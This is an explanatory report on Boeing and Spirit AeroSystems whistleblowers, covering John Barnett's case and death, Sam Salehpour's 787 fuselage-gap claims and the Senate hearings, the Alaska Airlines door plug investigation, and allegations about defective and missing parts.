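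The whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto lists the rulings in *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case's Legal Docket* (2024). In May 2022 the judge refused Boeing's request to dismiss part of the case, which meant that Barnett had alleged enough to be heard but still had to prove it. That November the judge threw out Boeing's counterclaim for breach of contract. In 2023 Barnett won two orders, one of them partial, for Boeing to hand over evidence.

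Barnett's deposition finally began in Charleston on March 7, 2024. Boeing's lawyers questioned him that day and his own lawyer, Brian Knowles, questioned him the next, for about 12 hours in all. Boeing's lawyers challenged parts of his account. For instance, Barnett recalled a doctor warning him in 2017 that the job would kill him, and a Boeing lawyer pointed out that his medical records contained no such warning. Barnett also said that the door plug blowout two months earlier was just what he had warned about when Boeing let mechanics check their own fasteners. Tully notes that this kind of self-inspection did not cause the blowout.

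### Barnett's death and what investigators found

Barnett, who was 62, was due to testify again on Saturday, March 9. When he did not arrive, his lawyers asked his hotel to check on him, and staff found him dead in his truck in the parking lot.

On May 17, 2024, after a ten-week investigation, the Charleston police and the county coroner concluded that Barnett had died by suicide. Surveillance video showed that nobody else had approached, entered or left his truck after he parked it the evening before he was found. The truck was locked, its key was in his pocket and investigators saw no sign of a break-in, according to Cornwell in *Boeing whistleblower John Barnett died by suicide, coroner rules*. Ballistics tests and an autopsy supported the conclusion. Police also found a notebook with his fingerprints on it that contained what they called in effect a suicide note, CBS News reported in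 *Boeing whistleblower John Barnett died by suicide, police investigation concludes*.

The coroner's report described anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and chronic stress from the whistleblower case. Barnett was also grieving for his wife, who had died in 2022. Police concluded that taking part in the legal process had made his condition worse. These findings do not settle whether Boeing had retaliated against him, which was not for the police or the coroner to decide. His mother, Vicky Stokes, told CBS News that she held Boeing partly responsible because the case had gone on for so long.

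### From missing parts to murder theories

Long before the investigators finished, people on social media were suggesting that Boeing had killed Barnett. Snopes (2024) found that the theory had spread quickly because he died in the middle of testifying against the company. On March 12 his lawyers said they had seen no sign that he would take his own life and asked the police to investigate fully. Their request was reasonable, but it probably made the theory sound more credible. Interest grew again that spring when Joshua Dean, who had reported problems at the Boeing supplier Spirit AeroSystems, died of an infection.

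The official findings don't support the theory, which also doesn't explain what Boeing would have gained. Newspapers had been reporting Barnett's allegations since 2019, the FAA had confirmed one of them before that, and the lawyers already had two days of his testimony on record. They released the transcripts in April.

Those transcripts and the FAA's memo were a better guide to what might be wrong with the 787. The Senate subcommittee published the memo in June 2024, a month after the police closed their case and more than seven years after the FAA wrote it. In May, the FAA had opened another investigation in South Carolina, into whether Boeing employees had skipped required 787 inspections and falsified the records. Boeing had reported the problem to the FAA after an employee spotted it. Scott Stocker, the head of the 787 program, told staff that the company would "celebrate" the employee,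 as Rogelberg reports in *Boeing changes its tune on whistleblowers after retaliation allegations and deaths* (2024).

The attention may have encouraged other witnesses to come forward. Tully's *Boeing whistleblower deaths are prompting 'more than 10' new witnesses* (2024) reports that Knowles said in May 2024 that more than ten of his clients at Boeing and its suppliers would soon speak publicly, and that they regarded Barnett and Dean as heroes. This is a lawyer's account of his own clients, but it suggests that the deaths had not frightened all of them into silence.

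### The family's lawsuit

In March 2025 Barnett's family sued Boeing for wrongful death in federal court in South Carolina. They accused the company of a "campaign of harassment, abuse and intimidation", according to ABC News' *The family of an airplane safety whistleblower is suing Boeing*, and argued that this had driven Barnett to suicide, not that he had been murdered.

The two sides announced a settlement in May, before Boeing had answered the claims in court. A filing that September showed that Boeing would pay at least $50,000, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, Claims Journal (2025) reported. A separate, confidential agreement would end the retaliation case, which Barnett's mother had continued on his behalf. Boeing denied that its actions had contributed to his death, and said it had acted "several years ago to review and address" the issues he raised.

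Federal judge Bruce Howe Hendricks declined to approve the $50,000 settlement in November 2025. She refused again in April 2026 because the court could not tell whether it was fair without also seeing the confidential settlement, Capriel reports in *Judge Again Rejects Boeing Whistleblower Suicide Settlement* (2026). If the agreements take effect, the retaliation case that Barnett began in 2017 will end without a trial.

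## Sam Salehpour, the 787 fuselage gaps and the hearings of April 17, 2024

A month after John Barnett's death, another Boeing employee publicly accused the company of building the 787 badly. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer with about 40 years in aerospace, said workers were forcing fuselage sections together and leaving gaps unfilled, which could make the aircraft wear out early. Boeing acknowledged that nearly 1,000 of the 787s in service had such gaps but said they were harmless. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much a very small gap matters, which inspection records alone can't settle.

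### How Boeing joins the fuselage sections

The 787's fuselage is mostly carbon composite, which consists of layers of carbon fiber set in hardened resin. Different factories make its large barrel-shaped sections, and no two fit together perfectly. Workers join them roughly as follows, according to FlightGlobal and to Gates in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*:

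1. They bring two sections together with a limited force, called fit-up force. A splice plate overlaps the join on the inside.
2. They look for gaps between the splice plate and the fuselage skin. If a gap is too large, they fill it with a shim, a thin piece of material that is usually fiberglass on the 787.
3. They apply a stronger force, called pull-up force, to align the sections for the last time.
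4. They fasten the sections together permanently.

Boeing's specification requires a shim in any gap wider than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper. These gaps lie between the skin and the splice plate behind it, so they do not open to the outside air.

Salehpour's main complaint was that workers pressed the parts together too hard when measuring the gaps between them. For example, if a gap is 0.020 inches wide under light pressure, workers should fill it with a shim. If they press much harder, the gap may shrink to 0.004 inches and pass without one. But the parts still don't fit, and the fasteners then have to hold them slightly bent for the rest of the aircraft's life.

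Every flight pressurizes the fuselage and then releases the pressure. Salehpour compared the effect on a badly fitted joint to bending a paper clip back and forth until it breaks. He also warned that drilling through a gap can leave debris between the parts, and that inspectors would probably miss the resulting damage.

### The figures in Salehpour's testimony

Salehpour set out his evidence for the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024). Much of it came from Boeing's own inspections and documents.

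| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.005 inches | The widest gap Boeing's specification allows without a shim |
| 10 pounds per foot | The fit-up force workers should use when measuring a gap |
| About 165 times | How far the force Boeing used exceeded the recommended level, according to Salehpour |
| 2,546 | Fasteners where Boeing inspections found a gap over the limit |
| 0.035 inches | The widest gap in those inspections |
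| Up to 98.7 percent | The share of gaps over the limit that had no shim, at two major joins on 28 aircraft |
| 53,400 to 11,800 flights | A Boeing researcher's estimate of how far excessive force and poor shimming could shorten an aircraft's life |
| More than 1,000 | Aircraft in service that Salehpour believed had unfilled gaps |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Salehpour also said Boeing was using 100 pounds of force, but did not explain how this fits with 165 times a limit of 10 pounds per foot. At the hearing he added that Boeing had found debris in the gaps 80 percent of the time.

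The estimate of 11,800 flights is probably the most worrying figure, because it came from inside Boeing and directly concerns the aircraft's lifespan. But it described what could happen to an aircraft built this way, and was not a measurement of cracks in real ones.

### What Boeing and the FAA already knew

Boeing, not Salehpour, discovered the gaps in 2020. That June, the FAA warned the company of "systemic manufacturing deficiencies" in how it joined major parts of the 787. The FAA also asked why Boeing had removed quality assurance staff from stages of assembly. Boeing largely stopped delivering 787s for almost two years while it inspected and repaired them, at a projected cost of $6.3 billion, The Chronicle reported. In August 2022, the FAA approved Boeing's fix and let deliveries resume.

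The FAA had also accepted that missing shims could shorten the life of some joints. After learning that workers had not followed the shimming requirements, it issued *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), a legally binding order to correct the unsafe condition on certain 787s.

In July 2023 the FAA ordered inspections of another Boeing aircraft, the 747-8, after Boeing traced cracks to missing or incorrect shims. The first aircraft with these cracks had made only 5,517 flights. But the 747-8 has an aluminum skin, in which a crack can keep growing with each flight. Composites like those in the 787 usually fail when their layers separate, so we can't use the 747-8 to estimate how quickly a 787 would deteriorate.

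### Boeing's defense

When Salehpour went public on April 9, 2024, Boeing called his claims about the 787's structure "inaccurate" and said it was fully confident in the aircraft, according to OPB's *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787* (2024). Boeing also rejected his call to ground the fleet, according to Flying's *Boeing Whistleblower Wants 787 Fleet Grounded*. On April 15, two days before he testified, the company invited reporters to its South Carolina factory to see its evidence.

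Boeing relied mainly on a fatigue test it began in 2010. Over five years, the test put an early 787 through the loads and pressure changes of 165,000 simulated flights, about four times the 40,000 the aircraft is designed to withstand. Steve Chisholm, a chief engineer at Boeing, said the test had found no fatigue in the composite structure.

In another test, engineers swung 300-pound spheres into a fuselage section until they broke one of its stiffening rods. They then applied, 40,000 times, loads 15 percent greater than those of a typical flight. The damage did not grow, The Chronicle reported.

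Boeing had also inspected 787s in service, including some due for their 12-year maintenance checks, and reported no fatigue in their composite structure. At the hearing, Senator Ron Johnson, citing an NBC report, said the company had inspected 689 of about 1,100 aircraft.

Salehpour replied that the test aircraft "did not see the excessive forces" he was worried about, and that Boeing should repeat the test on an aircraft built with those forces. Boeing said that the test aircraft had gaps too. Both statements could be true, because workers may not have used the same force to close the gaps on that aircraft. The test answers Salehpour's concern only to the extent that the aircraft's joins resembled later ones, and Boeing has not published enough data to show how closely they did. He testified that he had repeatedly asked for tests of the higher force and never received any.

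The inspections of aircraft in service are weaker evidence than they seem, because the aircraft may not have been old enough for the problem to appear. An aircraft that makes two flights a day takes about 16 years to reach 11,800 flights, and in April 2024 the oldest 787s had been in service for less than 13 years.

### Two figures of about 99 percent

Salehpour said that nearly 99 percent of the oversized gaps had no shim. Chisholm said the truth was "exactly opposite" and that close to 99 percent of the measurements had met the 0.005-inch limit. Both figures could be correct, because Chisholm counted every fastener hole in the inspected joins, while Salehpour counted only places where the gap was already too wide. If 10 of 1,000 holes have oversized gaps and none of those 10 has a shim, then 99 percent of the holes meet the limit and 100 percent of the oversized gaps are unfilled.

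The two accounts don't quite match. Chisholm said Boeing had checked about 2,000 fasteners at each of five joins on 26 aircraft, or roughly 260,000. One percent of that is 2,600, but Salehpour told reporters that nearly 8,000 oversized gaps had no shim, which would be about 3 percent. The two sides may have counted gaps differently. Neither percentage shows whether an unfilled gap is dangerous.

### An outside engineer checks the numbers

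The best public attempt to answer that question came from John Hart-Smith, a retired Boeing engineer and expert on composite structures. He had little reason to flatter the company, because when he warned in the early 2000s that joining one-piece barrels would be extremely expensive, managers told him not to interfere. Gates, a Seattle Times reporter, asked him to examine the inspection data Salehpour relied on.

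Hart-Smith used microstrains to measure the effect of closing a gap. One microstrain is a stretch of one millionth of a material's length. He estimated that about 1,000 microstrains would cause the first barely detectable damage around a fastener and about 3,000 would break the composite. Closing a gap of 0.11 inches would produce about 1,000.

This agrees with a rough calculation. If closing a gap changes the fuselage's radius by the width of the gap, the strain is the gap divided by the radius. The 787's radius is about 115 inches, so a 0.11-inch gap would produce a strain of a little under 0.001, or 1,000 microstrains. The widest gap in Boeing's sample, 0.035 inches, would produce only about 300.

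Salehpour also pointed to a 0.09-inch gap in a 2013 test. Boeing said it had created that gap artificially, but he had seen no sign of this in the test documents. Hart-Smith estimated that even that gap would be slightly too small to cause damage.

Hart-Smith agreed that too much force could in theory damage the structure, but thought the gaps were too small to cause this. He also cited research showing that damage around a fastener in a composite tends to limit itself, because the resin softens and spreads the load. Salehpour's lawyers strongly disagreed with Hart-Smith's conclusions. Salehpour replied that the point about softening applied only to properly shimmed aircraft, and that Boeing usually failed to shim properly.

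Hart-Smith did not have all of Boeing's data, and his calculation doesn't cover the drilling debris. Salehpour told the Senate that he had taken many classes in stress analysis but was not a specialist in it. Based on the public evidence, Salehpour seems to have been right that Boeing left many gaps unfilled, but he was probably wrong that the measured gaps made a catastrophe likely.

### What the FAA has concluded

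Salehpour took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024, and it opened an investigation. His lawyer, Debra Katz, says the agency told her in December 2024 that it had finished its report and would issue it immediately. In June 2025 she wrote to the FAA's acting head to complain that the agency still had not issued the report, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*.

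Katz, Salehpour's lawyer, said she had understood from an FAA investigator that many of his concerns "had been substantiated". The investigator gave her no specifics, so this is her impression of the conversation. The FAA does not appear to have published the report since, and there is no public official verdict on Salehpour's claims.

Two later FAA orders support his general argument about force and gaps. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA ordered inspections of the forward pressure bulkhead, a wall near the nose that helps hold in cabin pressure, on 135 US-registered 787s. The agency cited "excessive gaps and pull-up" and warned that cracks could develop before the regular inspections began.

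In August 2026 the FAA ordered repeated ultrasonic inspections of joints between the wing and body on 17 US-registered 787s. Boeing's investigation had found that shim gaps might be too large and that high pull-up forces might cause cracks at the fastener holes, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026). The agency warned that undetected cracks could eventually weaken the wing until the aircraft could no longer fly safely. Boeing told FlightGlobal that it had corrected the cause in production and that the 787 fleet could continue to fly normally.

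This is very close to the process Salehpour described. But neither order mentions him, and neither concerns the two fuselage joins at the center of his testimony. The orders show that poor shimming can be dangerous in some parts of a 787, which makes it harder to dismiss his concern as fanciful, but they don't refute Hart-Smith's analysis of the fuselage.

### The Air India crash of June 2025

Katz's letter became public on June 12, 2025, the day an Air India 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the first fatal crash of a 787, so it renewed attention to earlier complaints about the aircraft.

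Investigators have not linked the crash to fuselage gaps or anything else Salehpour reported. In their preliminary report in July 2025, they found that both fuel control switches had moved to the cutoff position, according to Shepardson, Ganapavaram and Lampert in *Boeing and FAA defend Boeing 787 fuel switch safety*. Later that month the head of the FAA said a mechanical problem with the fuel control unit did not appear to be the cause, according to New India Abroad's *FAA sees no mechanical issue with 787 Boeing fuel control unit* (2025).

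A year after the crash, India's investigators still had no date for a final report, Gokulan writes in *One year after India's deadliest air disaster*. By August 2026 they had moved away from the theory that the switches malfunctioned, according to the German aviation site aero.de in *Indien* (2026), but had not published a full explanation.

### Alleged retaliation

Salehpour said he had spent three years raising his concerns inside Boeing before he went public. In the 1980s he had shared a commute with an engineer who was worried about the O-ring seals on the Challenger space shuttle. The seals failed in 1986, killing seven people, and Salehpour said he had resolved to speak up if he were ever in a similar position.

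In April 2021 Salehpour began showing managers a presentation about the gaps. He invited about 30 employees to a meeting that June, but says his manager made him shorten it and admit only a few of them. In August two other Boeing quality engineers circulated a paper concluding that the company's inspections did not estimate the gaps properly. Salehpour tried to arrange more meetings, and says his manager canceled at least one.

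That fall he learned that managers planned to move him to the 777 program. He emailed them that "kicking me out of the program because I am raising safety concerns" would help nobody. Boeing transferred him in 2022. The email shows that he saw the move as punishment at the time, but not why his managers made it.

Salehpour reported a different problem on the 777. He said that Boeing had introduced a new method of assembling the fuselage without redesigning the parts to suit it, and that hundreds of aircraft had parts that did not line up. He testified that workers used cranes to force the parts into place and that he had seen people jumping on pieces of an aircraft, which he called "the Tarzan effect". According to Fortune (2024), Boeing disputes that workers jumped on the parts.

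Salehpour said his supervisor treated him with increasing hostility. He said that after a meeting in April 2023, the supervisor told him he "would have killed anyone who said what you said" if the person had come from another group. Salehpour included evidence of the remark in an ethics complaint but said Boeing took no action. He also said the supervisor berated him for 40 minutes on his personal phone. In March 2024 the supervisor had a colleague remove Salehpour from a meeting after he questioned how Boeing built the 777.

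Senator Richard Blumenthal showed the hearing a picture of a damaged tire from Salehpour's car and suggested that someone had driven a bolt into it as a threat. Salehpour said a repairman had told him the object did not get there through normal driving. He said he believed it had happened at work but had "no proof of that".

Boeing denied Salehpour's allegations, including retaliation, according to KREM's *Boeing whistleblower warns of 'shortcuts' in 787, 777 Dreamliner production*. In May 2024 he filed a complaint with OSHA, the agency that had handled Barnett's case. Hart-Smith rejected Salehpour's conclusion about the gaps but believed his account of retaliation. "They wouldn't listen to me either," he said. Hart-Smith sympathized because he had a similar history, but he had not witnessed any of the incidents.

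### The investigations subcommittee's hearing

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had opened its inquiry into Boeing after Salehpour contacted Blumenthal's staff. Blumenthal, who also chaired a September hearing with former OpenAI insiders, called four witnesses for April 17: Salehpour, Ed Pierson, Joe Jacobsen and Shawn Pruchnicki. Rev's *Boeing Whistleblowers Testify Before Senate* contains much of the exchange.

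When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the 787 and 777 were safe, Salehpour said that Boeing was not building them to specification and that its methods increased the risk as the aircraft aged, but he did not predict an imminent crash. This was a more moderate claim than his call to ground the 787 fleet, and it is easier to defend.

Pierson, who had asked Boeing to stop the 737 line in 2018, said that the factory conditions behind the two 737 MAX crashes had also led to the door plug blowout. He said that manufacturing defects had triggered the crashes, "not MCAS software", but acknowledged when Johnson pressed him that MCAS had played a significant role. He also said his foundation had found more than 1,200 reports of system malfunctions on 53 new MAX aircraft at Alaska Airlines, but again gave no comparable figure for other models.

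Jacobsen had worked on aircraft certification at the FAA for 25 years. He first heard of MCAS a week after the Lion Air crash, and said that at least half a dozen experienced FAA engineers in Seattle would have rejected the original design had they known about it. He accused the FAA's leaders of helping Boeing keep the later review of the MAX focused on MCAS, and said that its pilot-alerting system still fell short of current standards. He also thought the agency had been half-hearted about the safety reforms Congress passed in 2020.

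Pruchnicki, a former airline pilot who teaches at Ohio State University, said that when he advises companies, he asks chief executives how often they meet their safety staff each week. Most tell him that someone else does it, although they find time for marketing and finance.

Republicans and Democrats both sympathized with the witnesses, but Johnson worried about frightening the public. He said there was "tremendous pressure society-wide to keep these planes flying", because grounding the 737 would do so much economic damage. That pressure also gives regulators a reason to hope that a warning is wrong.

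Senator Roger Marshall suggested that an aviation research institute at Wichita State University stress-test some of the aircraft. An independent test of a 787 with the gaps and forces Salehpour described would do more to settle the dispute than further testimony from either side.

### The Commerce Committee and the expert panel

The Senate Commerce Committee held its own hearing that day with three members of the panel that had reported on Boeing's safety culture in February. They were Javier de Luis, an aeronautics lecturer at MIT whose sister died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight; Tracy Dillinger, a safety culture specialist at NASA; and Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California.

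Congress had ordered the review in its 2020 reform law. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It did not investigate individual accidents or Salehpour's claims, and it had done most of its work before the door plug blew out.

The panel's central finding was a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. De Luis told the senators that employees heard managers say safety came first but saw them push to deliver aircraft. Employees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

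Boeing's formal procedures for managing safety followed international standards, but the panel found them so complicated, and so often revised, that many employees did not understand their own part in them. It also reported "a lack of awareness of safety-related metrics" throughout the company, and criticized Boeing for giving too little weight to pilots' views and to how people interact with an aircraft's systems.

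The findings on delegated certification were more mixed. Boeing had reorganized the unit whose employees act for the FAA, and the panel thought this had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them. However, managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The panel made 53 recommendations and asked Boeing to produce a plan within six months for acting on them.

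This makes Salehpour's account that his managers punished him more plausible, though it does not prove it. He had told the investigations subcommittee that Boeing encouraged employees to use Speak Up, its internal channel for safety and quality concerns, but that "speaking up at Boeing comes at a cost". He said several engineers had privately agreed with him but were too afraid to say so in public.

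Boeing soon had similar evidence from its own factories. In May 2024 it surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing employees, and only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Some of the others may have been neutral, but Boeing concluded that "schedule pressure is still significant".

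## The door plug and the inspectors of the 737 factories

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. Engineers can argue about whether the gaps in the 787's fuselage are dangerous, but nobody disputes the danger of the missing bolts. Quality staff at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselage, had already complained about misdrilled holes, lost parts and rushed inspections. None of them had complained about the plug, but the accident made reporters and senators far more interested in their complaints.

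### How the plug came off

The fullest account of the accident is the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The plug came off at about 14,800 feet, less than six minutes after takeoff, and left a hole roughly two and a half feet wide and five feet high. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a teenage boy. Flight attendants saw five empty seats beside the hole and believed they had lost passengers, but nobody had been sitting in the two seats closest to it. The pilots landed about 14 minutes later. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

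Fittings on the fuselage frame stop the plug from moving outward unless it first slides upward, clear of them. Four bolts prevent that upward movement. Without the bolts, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch during earlier flights until it slipped free. A routine check before takeoff would not have revealed the movement. According to Michigan Public (2025), investigators said at the board's final meeting that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident.

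### Three weeks at the Renton factory

Spirit installed the plug at its factory in Wichita, Kansas, with all four bolts in place. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton on August 31, 2023. The NTSB reconstructed what happened next from work records, text messages and photographs.

| September 2023 | Events at Renton |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets next to the plug and write a nonconformance report. Spirit agrees to fix them. |
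| 6 | A Spirit contractor records replacing the rivets. Boeing quality staff find that someone has "just painted over" them. |
| 8 | Spirit says the damage is acceptable. |
| 11 | Boeing disagrees and insists on new rivets. |
| 17 | Managers discuss opening the plug to reach the rivets. An entry in a tracking system notes that any removal needs a written record first. |
| 18 | Someone opens the plug, which requires taking out the four bolts. |
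| 19 | Someone closes the plug between 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. A photograph shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. |
| 20 | A Boeing inspector signs off the job. Interior panels already cover the plug. |

Boeing's rules required a removal record for opening the plug. The record would have canceled the plug's earlier approval, listed the steps for putting it back and called for a quality inspection at the end. Nobody created one, so no inspector knew there was anything to check. The inspector who signed off on the job on September 20 told investigators that she had only verified that the steps for the rivets were complete and had not looked at the aircraft.

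Investigators never learned who opened or closed the plug. Only Boeing's 24-person door team had permission to open or close it. The team's one member with long experience with door plugs was on leave on September 18 and 19. The four other members investigators interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. No one from the team was on duty when the plug was closed.

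In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told reporters that "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. At a hearing that August she agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it. The NTSB had already cut off Boeing's access to new investigative material because the company had released information without permission.

The lapse may have been rare for door plugs. Boeing had proper records of the 62 earlier times workers opened or removed one, and inspections of other 737 MAX 9s after the accident found the bolts in place on every aircraft checked. But workers often failed to record the removal of other parts.

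### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers the "adequate training, guidance, and oversight" that they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It also blamed the FAA for failing to make sure Boeing fixed repeated problems with that process.

The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and gave more space to exceptions than to cases where workers needed a record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 regulatory compliance issues involved the instruction, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised seven. The FAA's inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023 but did not mention the instruction in any of them.

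Boeing employees filed 35 reports about the removal instruction through the company's Speak Up channel between January 2019 and April 2024. Some of these may date from after the accident, and ten were still under investigation in April 2024. Boeing had begun a risk assessment of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory. The Speak Up reports are probably the closest thing to an insider warning of the accident. They came from employees who never testified in Congress and whose names are not public.

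The NTSB concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or determine whether there was undue pressure on the production line. Most of the production workers it interviewed regarded deadlines as a normal part of the job, and none said that anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals for raising concerns, and one door team leader doubted that anonymous reports stayed anonymous. The board planned a wider survey for October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike two weeks before it was due to start, and the board eventually dropped it. The accident fits the whistleblowers' claim that Boeing put speed ahead of quality, but the investigation did not confirm it.

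### Joshua Dean and the misdrilled holes

Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit's Wichita factory. In October 2022 he found misdrilled holes around the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome-shaped wall that seals the back of a 737's cabin. He told a supervisor that it was the worst problem he had found in a year and a half as an auditor, according to The Columbian. Dean said Spirit's managers did nothing.

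Spirit fired Dean in April 2023. That August, Boeing found misdrilled holes in the same part of the aircraft, and repairs delayed deliveries for several months. He believed these were the holes he had reported ten months earlier.

His former colleague Lance Thompson told The Columbian that Dean had reported the holes at the time. Dean also gave evidence for a lawsuit by Spirit's shareholders, who set out his account in their *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2023). They accused Spirit of misleading investors about the number of defects at its factory. Their documents included internal emails and an ethics complaint going back to February 2022, according to OPB's *A recent lawsuit alleges ‘excessive’ defects at Boeing parts supplier* (2024). Spirit strongly disagreed with the allegations.

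Dean's dismissal is less clear-cut than his warning about the holes. Spirit said it fired him for falsifying audits of the fittings that attach the tail fin to the fuselage. Another auditor had found cracks in about 40 percent of these fittings, and Dean acknowledged he had missed the problem while focusing on the holes.

Thompson said that he and Dean were supposed to judge whether the factory's processes worked, but that Dean preferred to stand over mechanics and watch for mistakes. This caught errors that others missed, but it kept him from finishing his assigned work. Thompson still thought Spirit had made Dean a scapegoat, partly because it had moved him to a different job months before firing him. Dean told Michigan Public (2024) that anyone who made too much trouble would "get the Josh treatment".

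Dean complained to the FAA, accusing Spirit of "serious and gross misconduct". In November 2023 the agency replied that his allegations "were appropriately addressed under an FAA-approved safety program", but that privacy rules prevented it from giving details. Gates and Rosenblatt wrote in *Whistleblower Josh Dean, of Boeing supplier Spirit AeroSystems, has died* that the letter seemed to confirm that his allegations had substance. This is a reasonable reading, but the FAA did not say which allegations it had confirmed, if any.

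Dean also filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, which dismissed it because he had missed the deadline, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Whistleblower for Boeing contractor Spirit Aerosystems dies*. He appealed but died on April 30, 2024, before the case was resolved.

Spirit agreed to pay the shareholders $29.2 million, and a federal judge approved the settlement on January 16, 2026, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Spirit AeroSystems Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. Because the suit settled, no jury decided whether Spirit had concealed the defects.

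### Santiago Paredes, the "showstopper"

Santiago Paredes spent about a decade inspecting finished 737 fuselages at Spirit before they went to Boeing. In a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, he said he often found up to 200 defects on parts that were almost ready to ship. He said he earned the nickname "showstopper" because he slowed production.

According to CBS (2024), Paredes filed an ethics complaint after his managers asked him to speed up his inspections. He said they ignored it, and he eventually resigned. Spirit told the BBC that it strongly disagreed with his allegations and was "vigorously defending" itself against them.

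There is less evidence for Paredes's account than for Dean's. Many of the 200 defects could have been small and easy to fix, so we can't judge from the number alone how dangerous the fuselages were. A final inspector's job is also to find defects before a fuselage leaves the factory. The more serious allegation is that managers wanted him to look less carefully, and the public evidence for this is mainly his own word. But Thompson gave a similar account of Spirit. He said that managers had told him to rush his audits and wanted staff to report fewer defects, which led mechanics to hide them.

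### Sam Mohawk's complaint at Renton

Sam Mohawk's job at Renton was to investigate nonconforming parts, the kind that John Barnett said were disappearing in Charleston. He contacted the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in May 2024 and filed a complaint with OSHA on June 11. The subcommittee published the complaint six days later, the night before Boeing's chief executive was due to testify.

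Mohawk said that nonconformance reports were up 300 percent from before the 737 MAX was grounded in 2019, and that the factory was losing hundreds of defective parts. He feared that some were ending up on new aircraft. Nonconforming parts had ended up on Boeing aircraft before. In 2021 the company settled an FAA case over nonconforming wing components on 178 737 MAX aircraft.

He also accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA. He said that in June 2023 the agency gave notice of an inspection while about 60 large parts, including 42 rudders, were outdoors, and that Boeing moved about 80 percent of them out of sight. When the inspectors saw the rest, they told Boeing to expand its storage and assign more staff. Mohawk said the hidden parts later went back outside or disappeared.

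Two months later, he said, the manager in charge of deciding what to do with defective 737 parts repeated an order to "cancel and delete" nonconformance reports.

Mohawk reported this through Speak Up. According to his complaint, nothing seemed to happen for months, and then Boeing sent his report to the managers he had accused. An internal channel needs someone independent to read the reports, particularly when employees already doubt that the channel will protect them, as the expert panel had found they did at Boeing.

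The FAA's special audit in early 2024 lends some support to his account. Auditors asked Renton for the record of a scrapped part, and Boeing could not retrieve it. They then found that a Boeing procedure wrongly allowed quality staff to delete such records, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The auditors also found defective parts without the proper tags and an unlocked storage area with a part inside. These findings confirm that Renton's controls were weak and that staff could delete records, but they do not establish that a manager ordered anyone to do so or that Boeing hid parts from inspectors.

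Boeing said it was reviewing the claims, according to Fortune (2024). Mohawk also alleged retaliation, and Blumenthal (2024) told the Senate that Boeing had threatened to fire Mohawk.

### Merle Meyers and the "bootleg form"

Merle Meyers worked for Boeing for 30 years and was a quality manager in Everett, Washington, where the company builds larger jets. He left in 2023. In April 2024, he told The New York Times that workers were under so much pressure to keep production moving that they took parts meant for other aircraft, used newly delivered parts before anyone had inspected them and tried to recover parts from scrap.

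He had documents to support the last of these claims. Boeing had a formal process for taking parts back from the reclamation area, where scrapped parts went. Meyers said that production workers bypassed it so often that staff in the area made up their own "bootleg form" to track who had taken what. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed several completed forms, some from as early as 2002. The forms covered wire bundles, a landing gear fitting and parts of 787 wings, among other things.

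The subcommittee published one form from June 2015. Whoever filled it in wrote that the parts had gone to reclamation by mistake and that engineers might be able to rework them. The person added that each part cost $41,000 and would take 18 months to replace.

Meyers said "sent in error" was a common excuse. It could also be true, since workers presumably sometimes send good parts to the wrong place. The forms are good evidence that parts left the reclamation area outside the normal process, and the entry from 2015 explains why someone might want them back. But the forms don't establish that a particular part was defective or that anyone installed it on an aircraft. The subcommittee's staff did not report whether Meyers had complained through Speak Up, or how Boeing explained the forms.

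### Mechanics who inspect their own work

Boeing had also spent years trying to reduce the number of quality inspections. It said that if mechanics verify their own work instead of waiting for an inspector, "wait time is eliminated". Each delay may be short, but delays add up over the many jobs a 737 requires.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the FAA's objections through a series of letters. In 2016, the agency complained that a 2015 Boeing policy allowed mechanics to approve certain tests without the authority to do so. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to fix it. Four months later, it adopted another policy that the FAA objected to.

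In three more letters in November 2017, the agency rejected "verifications" as a substitute for inspections and accused Boeing of getting around approved procedures. The FAA approves Boeing's main procedures in advance, but Boeing only has to notify it of changes to the more detailed instructions that workers use. The FAA found that some of these instructions appeared to contradict the approved procedures. After a 2015 audit, Boeing had promised to correct this problem, and in January 2018 it promised again to revise the documents.

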